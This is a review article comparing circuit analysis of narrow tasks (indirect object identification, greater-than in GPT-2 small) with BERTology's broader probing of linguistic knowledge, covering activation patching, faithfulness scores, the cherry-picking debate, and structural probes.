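# Narrow algorithmic tasks and broad linguistic competence as targets of circuit analysis in language models

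## What circuit analysis and BERTology each set out to explain

A language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to compute how probable each possible next word is, given a stretch of text. Nobody writes down the rules that the trained network follows, so interpretability researchers try to work them out from the network's internal numbers and its behaviour.

In circuit analysis, researchers usually try to explain one small behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, in terms of a few internal parts of the model and the connections between them. BERTology is an older line of work, mostly from 2018 on, named after BERT, a model that Google released that year. Its researchers try to explain much more broadly what BERT and similar models have learned about language, from parts of speech to the structure of whole sentences.

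### Inside a language model

Nearly all the models in this literature are transformers, and Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give a compact account of how one works. The model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. A layer never overwrites a token's vector. It computes something and adds the result on:

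h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + a + f

Here h is the vector for one token, a is the output of the layer's attention part, and f is the output of its feed-forward part. The running total h is called the residual stream.

Attention heads move information from one token to another. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, then adds in a weighted mixture of the information stored there. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often studied in circuit work, has 12 layers of 12 heads. The feed-forward part of a layer, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time, so it can transform the information there but cannot bring in any from other positions.

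After the last layer the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard function, the softmax, turns them into probabilities. Only the gaps between logits matter. Adding 1 to all of them changes nothing, while a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable. That is next-token prediction; to produce longer text, the model appends a token and runs again. (BERT is a little different, since it predicts hidden words from the text on both sides of them.)

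### Circuits, and the experiments that find them

Every component adds its output to the same residual stream, so the input to any component is a sum of earlier outputs, and the model can be drawn as a graph. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines the nodes as attention heads and MLPs, with an edge from each component to every later one that receives its output. GPT-2 small has 32,491 such edges. A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges (a subgraph) that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. Circuit discovery is any procedure, manual or automatic, for selecting that subset.

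The behaviour in question is called a "task". As Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) point out in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, nobody specifies a task formally. Researchers start with a concept, such as addition, and turn it into a dataset of prompts with correct answers, which in practice defines the task. Two examples recur throughout the literature. Indirect object identification (IOI) is completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the greater-than task is completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.

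Researchers test whether a component matters for a task by ablating it, which means removing its output and measuring how performance changes. They must replace the output with other values because later layers still need input. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, the study that worked out the IOI circuit, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) used the component's average output over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. This average removes information that varies between sentences (which name is where) and preserves what is constant (that a name should come next). They objected to using zero, the obvious choice, because it is an arbitrary value and later components may depend on the missing component's usual average. Zero ablation also gave them noisy results.

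The filler therefore partly determines which behavior the circuit explains. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) recommend using zeros if the circuit should include the components that determine that a name is due, and averages if it should include only the components that choose between the names.

A component's activation, meaning its output on a particular input, can also be replaced with its activation from a different prompt, which is called activation patching. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation overwritten by the saved one. The experimenter measures how much the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change, then repeats this for every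 other component of interest. If the swap pushes the answer from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about which landmark the sentence mentions. A component that detects only that the sentence is in English has the same output in both runs, so patching it has no effect. Because patching traces only the differences between the two prompts, choosing them is a large part of the experiment.

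The direction of copying also matters. Researchers call the prompt that elicits the behaviour "clean" and its altered counterpart "corrupted". Copying corrupted activations into a clean run shows which ones the behaviour needs, while copying clean activations into a corrupted run shows which ones are enough to restore it. Suppose a component gives the right output only when two earlier components, A and B, both do. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so the first experiment detects both. Restoring only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted, so the second experiment detects neither. If either A or B were sufficient on its own, the second experiment would detect both and the first would miss them.

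The usual measure of how far the answer moved is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct next token minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. For IOI, that means the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small over 100,000 examples, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Where different measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust this one most. A component that raises both logits equally doesn't change the difference, and each component's contribution adds to the total. However, a corrupted run often starts out strongly favouring the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model and flattens its predictions can look like an improvement.

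### Scoring a circuit

A circuit is worth studying only if it does roughly what the whole model does. The test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. The resulting score is the circuit's faithfulness, which Rai, Geva and Yao define as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, G is the full model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the "empty circuit", with every component ablated. Say the full model has a logit difference of 4.0 and the empty circuit 0.5. There is then a gap of 3.5 to account for. A circuit that reaches 3.3 by itself accounts for 2.8 of it, and f = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8.

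This score can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so reading it as a percentage can mislead. If the circuit reached 4.7, more than the full model, the score would be 1.2. This can happen because some components reduce the model's preference for the right answer. Wang and colleagues found heads of this kind in GPT-2 small, and a circuit that leaves them out will tend to exceed the full model. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this as an unsolved problem, since a circuit with only half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones may seem to have recovered everything. A circuit that reached only 0.15 would score −0.1 because it would favour the right answer less than the empty circuit does. Published scores can be extreme. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), a study of sentences that are easy to misread at first, reports a score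 of 3.48 for one circuit in a small model, Pythia-70m, and 0.07 for another in a model from Google's Gemma family.

Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. The published figure of 87 per cent for the IOI circuit comes from a simpler formula, which divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's without subtracting the empty circuit's. On the invented numbers above, that formula would give 82.5 per cent instead of 80. Miller and colleagues retested the circuit under several reasonable-looking set-ups. When they ablated individual edges instead of whole nodes, and kept to the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100 per cent, which is worrying because this set-up matches the original hypothesis best. Ablating at every token position consistently lowered the score. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts, so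 the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing discovery methods, addresses part of this problem by splitting faithfulness into two measures. The first is higher when a circuit performs better. The second is the distance of the faithfulness score from 1, so a score above 1 also counts as an error. Both combine results from many circuit sizes, so neither depends on a single arbitrary cut-off.

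Edge overlap compares two circuits by dividing the number of edges they share by the number found in either (the Jaccard similarity). Two circuits of 100 edges with 60 in common have an overlap of 60 / 140, or about 0.43, while two random selections of 5 per cent of a model's edges would score about 0.03. High overlap does not show that both circuits work. Hanna and colleagues compared two fast discovery methods whose circuits both shared most of their components with reference circuits, but one method's circuits were more faithful. They concluded that measuring overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness.

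### Probes, minimal pairs and BLiMP

*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers et al., 2020) surveys more than 150 studies of BERT. Much of the survey concerns what linguistic and world knowledge BERT acquires and where in the network that knowledge might be stored. This research is not organized around a single task, and researchers usually do not claim to have traced a complete path from input to output.

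A common tool for this work is the probe, a classifier trained to predict some linguistic property from a model's internal representations (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). A researcher might run a model on sentences in which every word has a part-of-speech label, save the activations at one layer, and train a small classifier to predict the labels from them. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the layer contains information about parts of speech. The probe alone cannot show whether the model uses that information. Ablation and patching can, at least for the prompts tested, because they change the activations and measure the effect.

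The other tool needs no access to the internals at all. A minimal pair consists of two sentences that differ in one respect, one of them grammatical and the other not: "She bought these books" and "She bought this books". If the model assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, it passes. (Circuit researchers use the same phrase for their clean and corrupted prompts, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". Those are both grammatical, and differ in which verb should follow.)

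The best-known collection is BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, which Warstadt and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs, and each set isolates one contrast in syntax, word form or meaning. The sets fall under 12 broader phenomena, such as agreement, binding (which noun a word like "himself" can refer to) and argument structure. A program generated the sentences from expert-written grammars, and human judgements agreed with the labels 96.4 per cent of the time. A model's score is the percentage of pairs it gets right, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

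Generating BLiMP's sentences from templates controls their length and word frequency and makes it practical to produce 67,000 pairs. However, *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises the resulting sentences for low structural diversity and implausible meanings. BLiMP therefore covers a broad range of phenomena, but a much narrower range of sentence types for each one.

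### Two communities

The targets differ partly because of who was doing the research. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recount this in *Mechanistic?*, a history of the term "mechanistic interpretability", which circuit researchers use for their field. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) published analyses of linguistic structure in neural networks as early as 2016, before transformers existed. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and by 2020 NLP's main conference, ACL, had an interpretability track.

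The circuits group began in computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in a series of posts that OpenAI researchers published from March 2020, to distinguish circuit work from methods that only highlight the important pixels in an image. Some of the group then moved to the AI company Anthropic, and in 2021 the work shifted from vision to language. It attracted people from outside NLP, many of them worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their results on blogs, forums and chat servers, and NLP researchers often did not know about this work. When the two groups did meet, some NLP researchers complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing old tools.

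Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the split as more cultural than technical, and the history of activation patching supports their view. A popular guide from the circuits side traced the technique to a 2022 paper, but other researchers had applied it to neural networks in 2020, including one group that used it to study gender bias in language models. Some differences in taste remain. Researchers from the NLP tradition are more likely to use linguistics as an analytic tool, while work from the circuits side still focuses on how a model's components interact.

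### Three questions of generality

Neither circuit analysis nor BERTology can assume that its findings generalize. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that a patching result doesn't show how the model behaves outside the prompts tested. A finding can also be general in several senses, and may be general in one but not another. For example, a head that copies names could serve a dozen tasks even if the IOI circuit as a whole failed on a passive sentence.

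A natural way to test whether a result holds across variants of a task is to find a circuit on one variant and measure its faithfulness on another. A variant keeps the relation between input and answer but changes the wording, complexity or subject matter. For example, the sentence might mention three people instead of two, or use single letters in place of names.

There is little reason to expect a whole circuit to carry over to other tasks, but part of one might, such as a head that does the same job in two circuits. The relevant evidence is edge overlap and patching.

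Researchers can also ask whether it holds for other grammatical constructions. Linguists see the same dependency between a filler and a gap in "I know who the teacher saw" and "the man who the teacher saw", where "who" is understood as the object of "saw". They also group together the contexts, such as negation, that license negative polarity items (words like "any" and "ever"). These groupings give researchers a theory of which constructions a model should handle alike, and they can check whether the model's components fit it. They have no such theory for an arbitrary pair of tasks.

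## The case for small, well-defined tasks

Circuit researchers have mostly chosen to study very small tasks. They reason that nobody can trace a behaviour from input to output without knowing the right output, and that the right output is clear only for simple behaviours. Two studies of GPT-2 small, the IOI study of 2022 and the greater-than study of 2023, became the templates for later work. GPT-2 small was by then orders of magnitude smaller than the best language models, which was part of its appeal.

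### The IOI prompts

Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates with slots for two names and, usually, a place and an object. The templates produce sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." and "Friends John and Mary found a ring at the school. John gave it to". The names come from a list of 100 English first names, and the places and objects come from a hand-made list of 20 common words. Every name, place and object is a single token, so a given position in a template always holds the same kind of word. Each template has a version with the first two names swapped, so a model cannot succeed by always picking the first name.

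GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of these sentences, but it gives the right name an average probability of only 49 per cent because other words could also come next.

For the corrupted prompts, the researchers kept the template but used three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The grammar is unchanged, but neither Alice nor Tom is the obvious answer. They also computed their ablation averages over three-name sentences. The normal prompts all repeat a name, so averaging over them would have preserved the information that a name is repeated.

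### One sentence through the circuit

A person could solve the task by finding all the names, crossing out any that appears twice, and giving the remaining one. Wang and colleagues claim that GPT-2 small does roughly this with 26 attention heads in seven classes. The table shows what each class does with the sentence about Mary and John. Head 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

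| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | marks "went" as the word after "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | signals that the name is a repeat, and where the first one is |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | gives the same signal by another route |
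| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | second "John" | turns the name-movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | varies | replaces the name-movers if they are ablated |

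At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend directly to the first "John". The induction heads, a type described in earlier research, detect the repeat indirectly. When a word recurs, they attend to whatever followed it last time. Here that is "went", which the previous-token heads have already marked as the word after "John". After these heads have run, the vector at the second "John" contains the information that the name is a repeat.

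That information has to reach the last word, "to", where the model makes its prediction. An attention head compares a query, a vector from the current position, with a key from each position it can attend to. It then copies a third vector, the value, from the positions where the query and key match well. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject, here "John") copy the information about the repeat from the second "John" to "to", where it becomes part of the name-movers' queries. As a result, the name-movers attend much less to "John". On average, 0.59 of their attention goes to the right name, and they copy that name into the output.

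The negative name-movers do the reverse of the name-movers. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads help the model hedge, since confident wrong answers incur a high loss in training. The backup heads contribute little unless the name-movers are removed.

### Finding the heads

The researchers worked backwards from the output, first measuring each head's direct effect on the logits. Ordinary activation patching could not isolate this effect, because changing a head's output also changes the input to later heads. They therefore introduced path patching, which changes a head's output only along a chosen route. They replaced the head's contribution to the final sum with its output on the three-name sentence, and held every other head at its original output. Only a few late heads had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference considerably, while patching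 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

A head could raise the logit of "Mary" for many reasons, so "Interpretability in the Wild" tests whether the name-mover heads copy names in general. The test takes the vector for a name early in the network, applies a head's weights as though the head attended only to that name, and checks whether the name is among the five tokens the result favours most. The name is among them more than 95 per cent of the time for all three name-movers, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head.

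Path patching into the name-movers' queries then turned up the four S-inhibition heads. To find out what these heads pass on, the researchers replaced their outputs with outputs from altered sentences. When the altered sentence had different names in the same positions, the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45. When it had the same repeated name but the first "Mary" and "John" in swapped positions, the logit difference went down to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". With both kinds of information reversed it was −3.16. A simple sum fits all the combinations they tried, with an average error of 7 per cent of the baseline:

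logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Position is 1 if the information about where the first "John" stands is correct and −1 if it is reversed. Name is 1 if the information about which name repeats is correct, 0 if it is random and −1 if it is reversed. The heads mostly pass on where the repeated name was, and only secondarily which name it was, so they depart a little from the simple recipe of crossing out the repeated name. Putting extra text in front of the sentence made almost no difference (3.56 before, 3.57 after), which suggests that the position is relative to the second "John".

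### Three tests of the IOI circuit

The circuit's faithfulness score of 87 per cent corresponds to a logit difference of about 3.1. Wang and colleagues did not think such a score was enough. When they ablated all three name-mover heads in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because backup heads took over. A circuit without the backup heads could therefore score well and still be an incomplete account of the model.

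They therefore added a test of completeness. Remove the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit C and the full model M, and compare the two logit differences, written F:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If the circuit contains everything that matters, it should still match the full model when any set of its components, K, is removed from both. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, too many to test, so the researchers sampled them. Removing random sets produced small mismatches, and so did removing a whole class of heads at a time. The researchers then built sets one component at a time, at each step choosing one that increased the mismatch. This search found sets with a mismatch as high as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference (the faithfulness score is the same percentage by coincidence). The sets mixed heads from several classes,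 and the researchers could not say what they had in common.

A test of minimality asks the opposite question, whether the circuit contains anything superfluous. For each head v, there should be some set K such that removing v as well makes a real difference:

minimality = |F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

The test must also remove an extra set of heads because a backup head, for instance, does very little while the name-mover heads are present. Every head passed, but the threshold was low, and some changed the result by only about 1 per cent of the original logit difference.

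As a baseline, the researchers tried a simpler circuit with 13 of the 26 heads, leaving out the backup and negative heads and keeping only the two main heads of each kind in the early classes. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, so by faithfulness alone, half of the full circuit could be removed. But the simpler circuit did worse on completeness, failing even with random sets, though both circuits failed about equally on the sets found by the step-by-step search.

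Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict an error. If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt, GPT-2 small ranked "John" above "Mary" 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. With an extra sentence about John instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent, so the added length did not cause the errors. Wang and colleagues concede that somebody could have thought of these examples without the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the extra "Mary", which their analysis does not cover.

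The largest gap in the account is probably the role of the feed-forward layers, which the study leaves unexplained. Ablating any one of them except the first did little harm, but ablating all of them after the first destroyed the behaviour.

### The greater-than circuit

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) uses a single template, "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", with 120 nouns for things that have a duration, centuries from the 1100s to the 1700s, and start years ending in 02 to 98. Much of this design is due to tokenization. GPT-2 reads "1732" as "17" and "32", so it can supply the last two digits as one token. But it reads "1700" as a single token and would never normally see "17" followed by "00", so the researchers left such years out.

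Since many end years are correct, a logit difference between one right token and one wrong token would not do. They used the probability difference instead, where YY stands for the last two digits of the start year:

probability difference = P(end years above YY) − P(end years up to and including YY)

The first measure ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 81.7 per cent on it over 10,000 prompts. A model that answered "99" every time would also score perfectly, so a second measure subtracts the probability of the year just before the start year from that of the year just after it. GPT-2 small scored 6.0 per cent on this measure, which shows that its cutoff moves with the start year.

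The corrupted prompts change the start year to end in 01. This makes nearly every end year correct, so a component that receives this input will tend to raise the probability of years that are too early for the real prompt. Path patching with these prompts identified the feed-forward layers (MLPs) in layers 8 to 11 and a few attention heads in layers 5 to 9.

The attention heads copy the digits of the start year to the last word, because an MLP cannot use information from another position. The MLPs then do the comparison. The researchers measured each MLP's contribution by multiplying its output by the matrix that turns the model's final vector into logits. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of exactly the years after the start year. MLP 11 raises those of roughly the next fifty years, in effect limiting how long the event can last. MLP 8 works mainly through later MLPs. Corrupting its contribution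 through them lowered performance by 39 per cent, while corrupting its direct contribution to the logits lowered it by 14 per cent.

None of the 3,072 neurons in MLP 10 computes greater-than on its own. Each neuron raises the scores of some years and lowers those of others in a fixed pattern, and the start year changes only the strength of that pattern. The combined effect of the ten most important neurons is a rough version of the right answer, and combining the top 100 or 200 gives a sharper one.

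In the final test, the researchers fed the real prompt to the circuit and the corrupted prompt to the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7 per cent, which they report as 89.5 per cent of the original. When they swapped the two prompts, it fell to −36.6 per cent. The circuit is thus necessary and nearly sufficient for this behaviour.

The model's internal vectors for the start years lie in numerical order around a curve, which seems useful for comparing numbers, but the model appears to rely on this order very little. When Hanna and colleagues removed the directions that carry it, performance hardly changed. A stronger method, which erases the year information that a linear classifier could read from the heads' outputs, lowered the probability difference only to 64.7 per cent.

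### Greater-than on other prompts

Hanna and colleagues also tested whether they had found a general mechanism for comparing numbers or one that only completes sentences about wars. They ran GPT-2 small on new prompts with the same kind of answer while ablating every connection outside the original circuit.

| Prompt | What GPT-2 small does | Original circuit |
|---|---|---|
| "started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | gives later years, correctly | recovers 98.8 per cent |
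| price of a luxury good, "from $17YY to $17" | gives higher numbers, correctly | recovers 88.9 per cent |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | gives higher numbers, correctly | recovers 67.8 per cent |
| "17YY is smaller than 17" | repeats YY, wrongly | not in use |
| "ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17" | gives later years, wrongly | in use |

The number sequence needed one more MLP and two more heads, which raised the score to 90.3 per cent. So similar tasks have similar circuits, with some variation.

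The greater-than circuit would correctly complete "17YY is smaller than 17", yet the model relies on an entirely different set of heads and MLPs for this prompt. When a sentence gives the end year and asks for the start, the model uses the greater-than circuit anyway and gives an impossible date. It makes the same mistake with years BC, which count down. The model even uses the circuit on short random sequences of numbers, where no order is required.

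Hanna and colleagues place GPT-2 small's mechanism for choosing a later year somewhere between memorization and real mathematical ability. The MLPs might simply store a list of later years for each start year. But the model can at least roughly detect that a sentence calls for a later number and find the number to start from, which takes more than recalling sentences from its training text. The checks were mostly qualitative and used only prompts that end in two digits, so they provide little evidence about numbers in general.

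### Why researchers choose such tasks

The two studies make a good case for small tasks. The answer to an IOI prompt is one name and one token, and changing a name or two in the prompt changes the answer while leaving the grammar as it was. Explaining how a model writes a summary would be harder. A summary has no single right answer to score, and no small change to the input would turn a good summary into a bad one and leave everything else alone. A summary is also many tokens long, and the model runs again for each, so the cause of a sentence would be spread over dozens of runs.

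Wang and colleagues say they chose indirect object identification (IOI) because it is linguistically meaningful and has a solution that people can interpret. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives similar reasons for using IOI: the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, and there are published results to compare with.

The study also needed a task on which the model sometimes fails, and by its measure 79.7 per cent of GPT-2 small's answers are correct. That is well below 99.3 per cent, perhaps because producing the right name is harder than ranking it above one other name.

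Small tasks also lead to claims precise enough to refute. Anyone can check whether "Head 9.9 copies the name it attends to" or "MLP 10 raises the years after the start year", because GPT-2's weights are public. Both teams reported checks with unfavorable results: the mismatched sets in the IOI study and the unused number order in the greater-than study. A vaguer claim, such as "the middle layers handle syntax", would be much harder to refute.

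Wang and colleagues compare such tasks to model organisms in biology. Biologists study fruit flies partly to learn about other organisms, and a very detailed account of one behaviour may likewise reveal things that are true of many. Their examples of such findings are backup heads, heads that make the right answer less likely, and heads that pass on a location instead of a name.

### The charge of cherry-picking

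Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, criticized this approach in a 2023 series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, and called the IOI task cherry-picked. His counterexample is a passage in which Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, and which ends "So Bob gave a gift of roller skates to". The right answer is Charlie, but Bob and Charlie both occur twice, so an algorithm that eliminates repeated names would answer "Alice". Casper found that GPT-2 small answers "Charlie". The model can therefore identify indirect objects in ways that the published algorithm does not cover, so the study explains only part of the ability that the task is named after.

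His broader complaint was that if researchers tried several tasks and published the one with a neat circuit, their results would make models look easier to understand than they are. In the papers he discussed, he found no explanation of how the tasks were chosen and no argument that they mattered for safety. He also thought the tasks were too easy. Anyone can quickly write down a procedure for IOI, which gives researchers a hypothesis to look for, whereas people use neural networks for problems that nobody knows how to program. He warned that finding a subnetwork that performs a task proves little, because other work had shown that deleting the unhelpful parts of a network can be enough to produce such a subnetwork.

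Casper praised the ablation tests in the IOI study. He thought exploratory research on toy problems should continue but should not make up most of the field's work.

### The dispute over narrow prompts

Olah, himself a circuits researcher, raised another objection in a discussion on LessWrong. He described an early attempt at Anthropic to find out how language models do arithmetic. He looked only at arithmetic expressions and soon had a promising explanation, but it no longer held when he went back to the full range of training text. The components he thought he understood also did other things, which were often their main function. He stressed that the investigation was casual, but he was much more worried that his account was misleading than that it was incomplete.

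Olah blames superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has components, so each component has several functions. Only one of these functions may be visible on a narrow set of prompts. This matters to Olah because he wants to know whether a model will be safe in situations unlike those researchers have tested.

A researcher at Redwood Research, where the IOI study was done, asked whether it would be just as good to train a small model only on IOI sentences and interpret that. The researcher had skimmed tens of thousands of passages of web text like GPT-2's training data and found the exact IOI pattern rather marginal to it. Olah replied that he might even prefer the small model. Because it would be trained only on the task, an explanation that covered the task would cover everything the model had learned to do. This would not settle how much the explanation reveals about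 real language models.

The post that started the discussion took the opposite view, that trying to understand a model without reference to its input is a mistake. Its example is a hypothetical attention head that suggests related nouns in news articles but turns off in computer code by attending to words that occur only there. Someone who read the head's weights one pair of words at a time would wrongly conclude that it suggests those nouns in code too. Olah accepted that researchers should use the data, but he worried about explanations that hold only on a narrow slice of it.

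### How far the replies go

The IOI researchers tested several heads in their circuit on sequences of random tokens, which have no names or grammar. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 attended to the previous token more than any other heads in the model, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five strongest induction heads. This is a fair answer to the criticism that the circuit is merely what remains after deleting everything unhelpful to the task, because such deletion would give no reason to expect these results. It also partly addresses Olah's concern, at least for these heads, though random tokens are not ordinary text either.

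The complaint that the answer was obvious in advance is right about the three-step recipe. But the experiments also revealed backup heads, negative heads, and a signal based mostly on position, which nobody would have predicted.

Casper's roller skates example does not refute the circuit, because Wang and colleagues defined their task by its templates and claimed nothing about other sentences. It does refute a reading of the paper in which GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects by eliminating repeated names. Later researchers have tested how well the circuit works on sentences closer to the original ones.

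A commenter who replied to Casper defended toy problems as a place to try out new methods. They require few resources, they isolate one difficulty at a time, and researchers can drop any method that does not scale. A task with a known circuit is especially useful because researchers can compare a new method's output with that circuit, which is one reason IOI has lasted so long. This defence holds even if the task is unimportant in itself, but it assumes that the known circuit is right, which the completeness test gives some reason to doubt.

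The IOI circuit's fame also makes rediscovering it an unreliable test for the AI agents that some researchers now build to carry out interpretability experiments by themselves. An agent could pass by recalling the circuit from the published literature. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit this way, with the name-movers and S-inhibition heads in the right roles, though it wrongly credits the work to Anthropic.

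None of these replies answers the complaint about selection. Wang and colleagues said they chose IOI because it has an interpretable solution, which is close to what Casper objected to. Choosing the task this way does not weaken their evidence about GPT-2 small on those prompts, but it means that their success, and that of the greater-than study, cannot show how many of a model's behaviours have circuits that people could understand.

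## The case for broad grammatical knowledge

People who know the rules of English can apply them to sentences of almost any shape, and linguists call this knowledge competence. A language model that completes one type of sentence correctly may have learned a general rule or only something about that type, and its score does not show which. On this view, finding out what a model has learned about grammar requires testing it on many constructions to see where it succeeds and fails.

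In *The Grammar of Transformers*, a review of research on syntax in language models, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) argue that no single test can establish syntactic competence. But they don't fault a study for looking at one phenomenon, and they want detailed and broad work side by side.

### Eight kinds of information, layer by layer

When BERT appeared, it was unclear whether such models had learned anything like the categories of grammar or only which words tend to occur together. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) looked for eight kinds of linguistic information in BERT, including parts of speech, phrases, grammatical links between words, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). Older language software computed such things in a fixed order, and the paper tested whether BERT's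 layers follow the same order.

BERT's weights were frozen so that training the probes could not change the model. Each probe received only BERT's vectors for one or two stretches of a sentence and predicted a label from them, so any information about the surrounding words had to come from BERT.

The researchers located the information in two ways. They gave a probe a weighted mixture of all the layers and let it learn the weights, so that large weights marked the useful layers. They also trained a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the improvement:

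gain from layer n = score with layers 0 to n − score with layers 0 to n − 1

Both measures produced the same order as the older software: parts of speech came first, followed by phrases, grammatical links, semantic roles and coreference. The measures differed on where in the network this happens. In the 24-layer version of BERT, the largest gains mostly came in layers 1 to 7, but the largest weights were in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues think that probes can classify many easy cases from shallow statistics, and that only the hard cases need the later layers. In the dataset they examined more closely, 89 per cent of part-of-speech labels were already correct at layer 0, where the vectors contain no context.

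The order also holds only on average. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the early layers label "toronto" as a place. The label changes to an organization, the sports team, only after probes on later layers identify "toronto" as what somebody "smoked".

In their 2020 survey, Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky found wide agreement that syntactic information is most prominent in BERT's middle layers, but less agreement about the order in which different kinds of linguistic information appear across the layers. Another group, using different probing tasks, identified parts of speech best from the middle layers too.

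### Recovering a parse tree from distances

Also in 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning asked whether a model's vectors contain the structure of a whole sentence. Their structural probe uses dependency trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. In "Cats often chase small mice", "cats", "often" and "mice" depend on "chase", and "small" depends on "mice". The distance between two words in the tree is the number of links between them.

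| | cats | often | chase | small | mice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cats | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| often | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| chase | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| small | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| mice | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

"Cats" and "often" are neighbours in the sentence but two links apart in the tree, so word order alone does not give these numbers.

The probe is a single matrix, B. Multiplying a word's vector h by B gives a new vector, and the squared distance between two of the new vectors should match the distance in the tree:

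‖B h(word i) − B h(word j)‖² ≈ number of links between i and j

Training adjusts B to minimize the average mismatch over all pairs of words in sentences with known trees. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) explains that the same B has to work for any sentence, so it cannot store individual trees.

Squaring the distances matters because many trees do not fit ordinary distances. "Cats", "often" and "mice" should each be 1 away from "chase" and 2 away from one another. With ordinary distances, each would have to lie on the opposite side of "chase" from both of the others, which is impossible for three points. Squared distances avoid this problem if "chase" is at the origin and every link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the other links. The path from "cats" to "small" then has three steps, so by Pythagoras the squared distance is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3.

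*A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) proves that each set of distances fits exactly one tree, so turning distances back into a tree is easy. *Derivational Probing* (2025) describes the usual procedure, Prim's algorithm, which starts from any word and keeps adding the nearest word outside the tree. Starting from "cats", it adds "chase", then "often" and "mice", then "small". A real probe's distances are never exactly 1 or 2, but the algorithm needs only their order. Researchers score the probe by the share of correct links in the tree.

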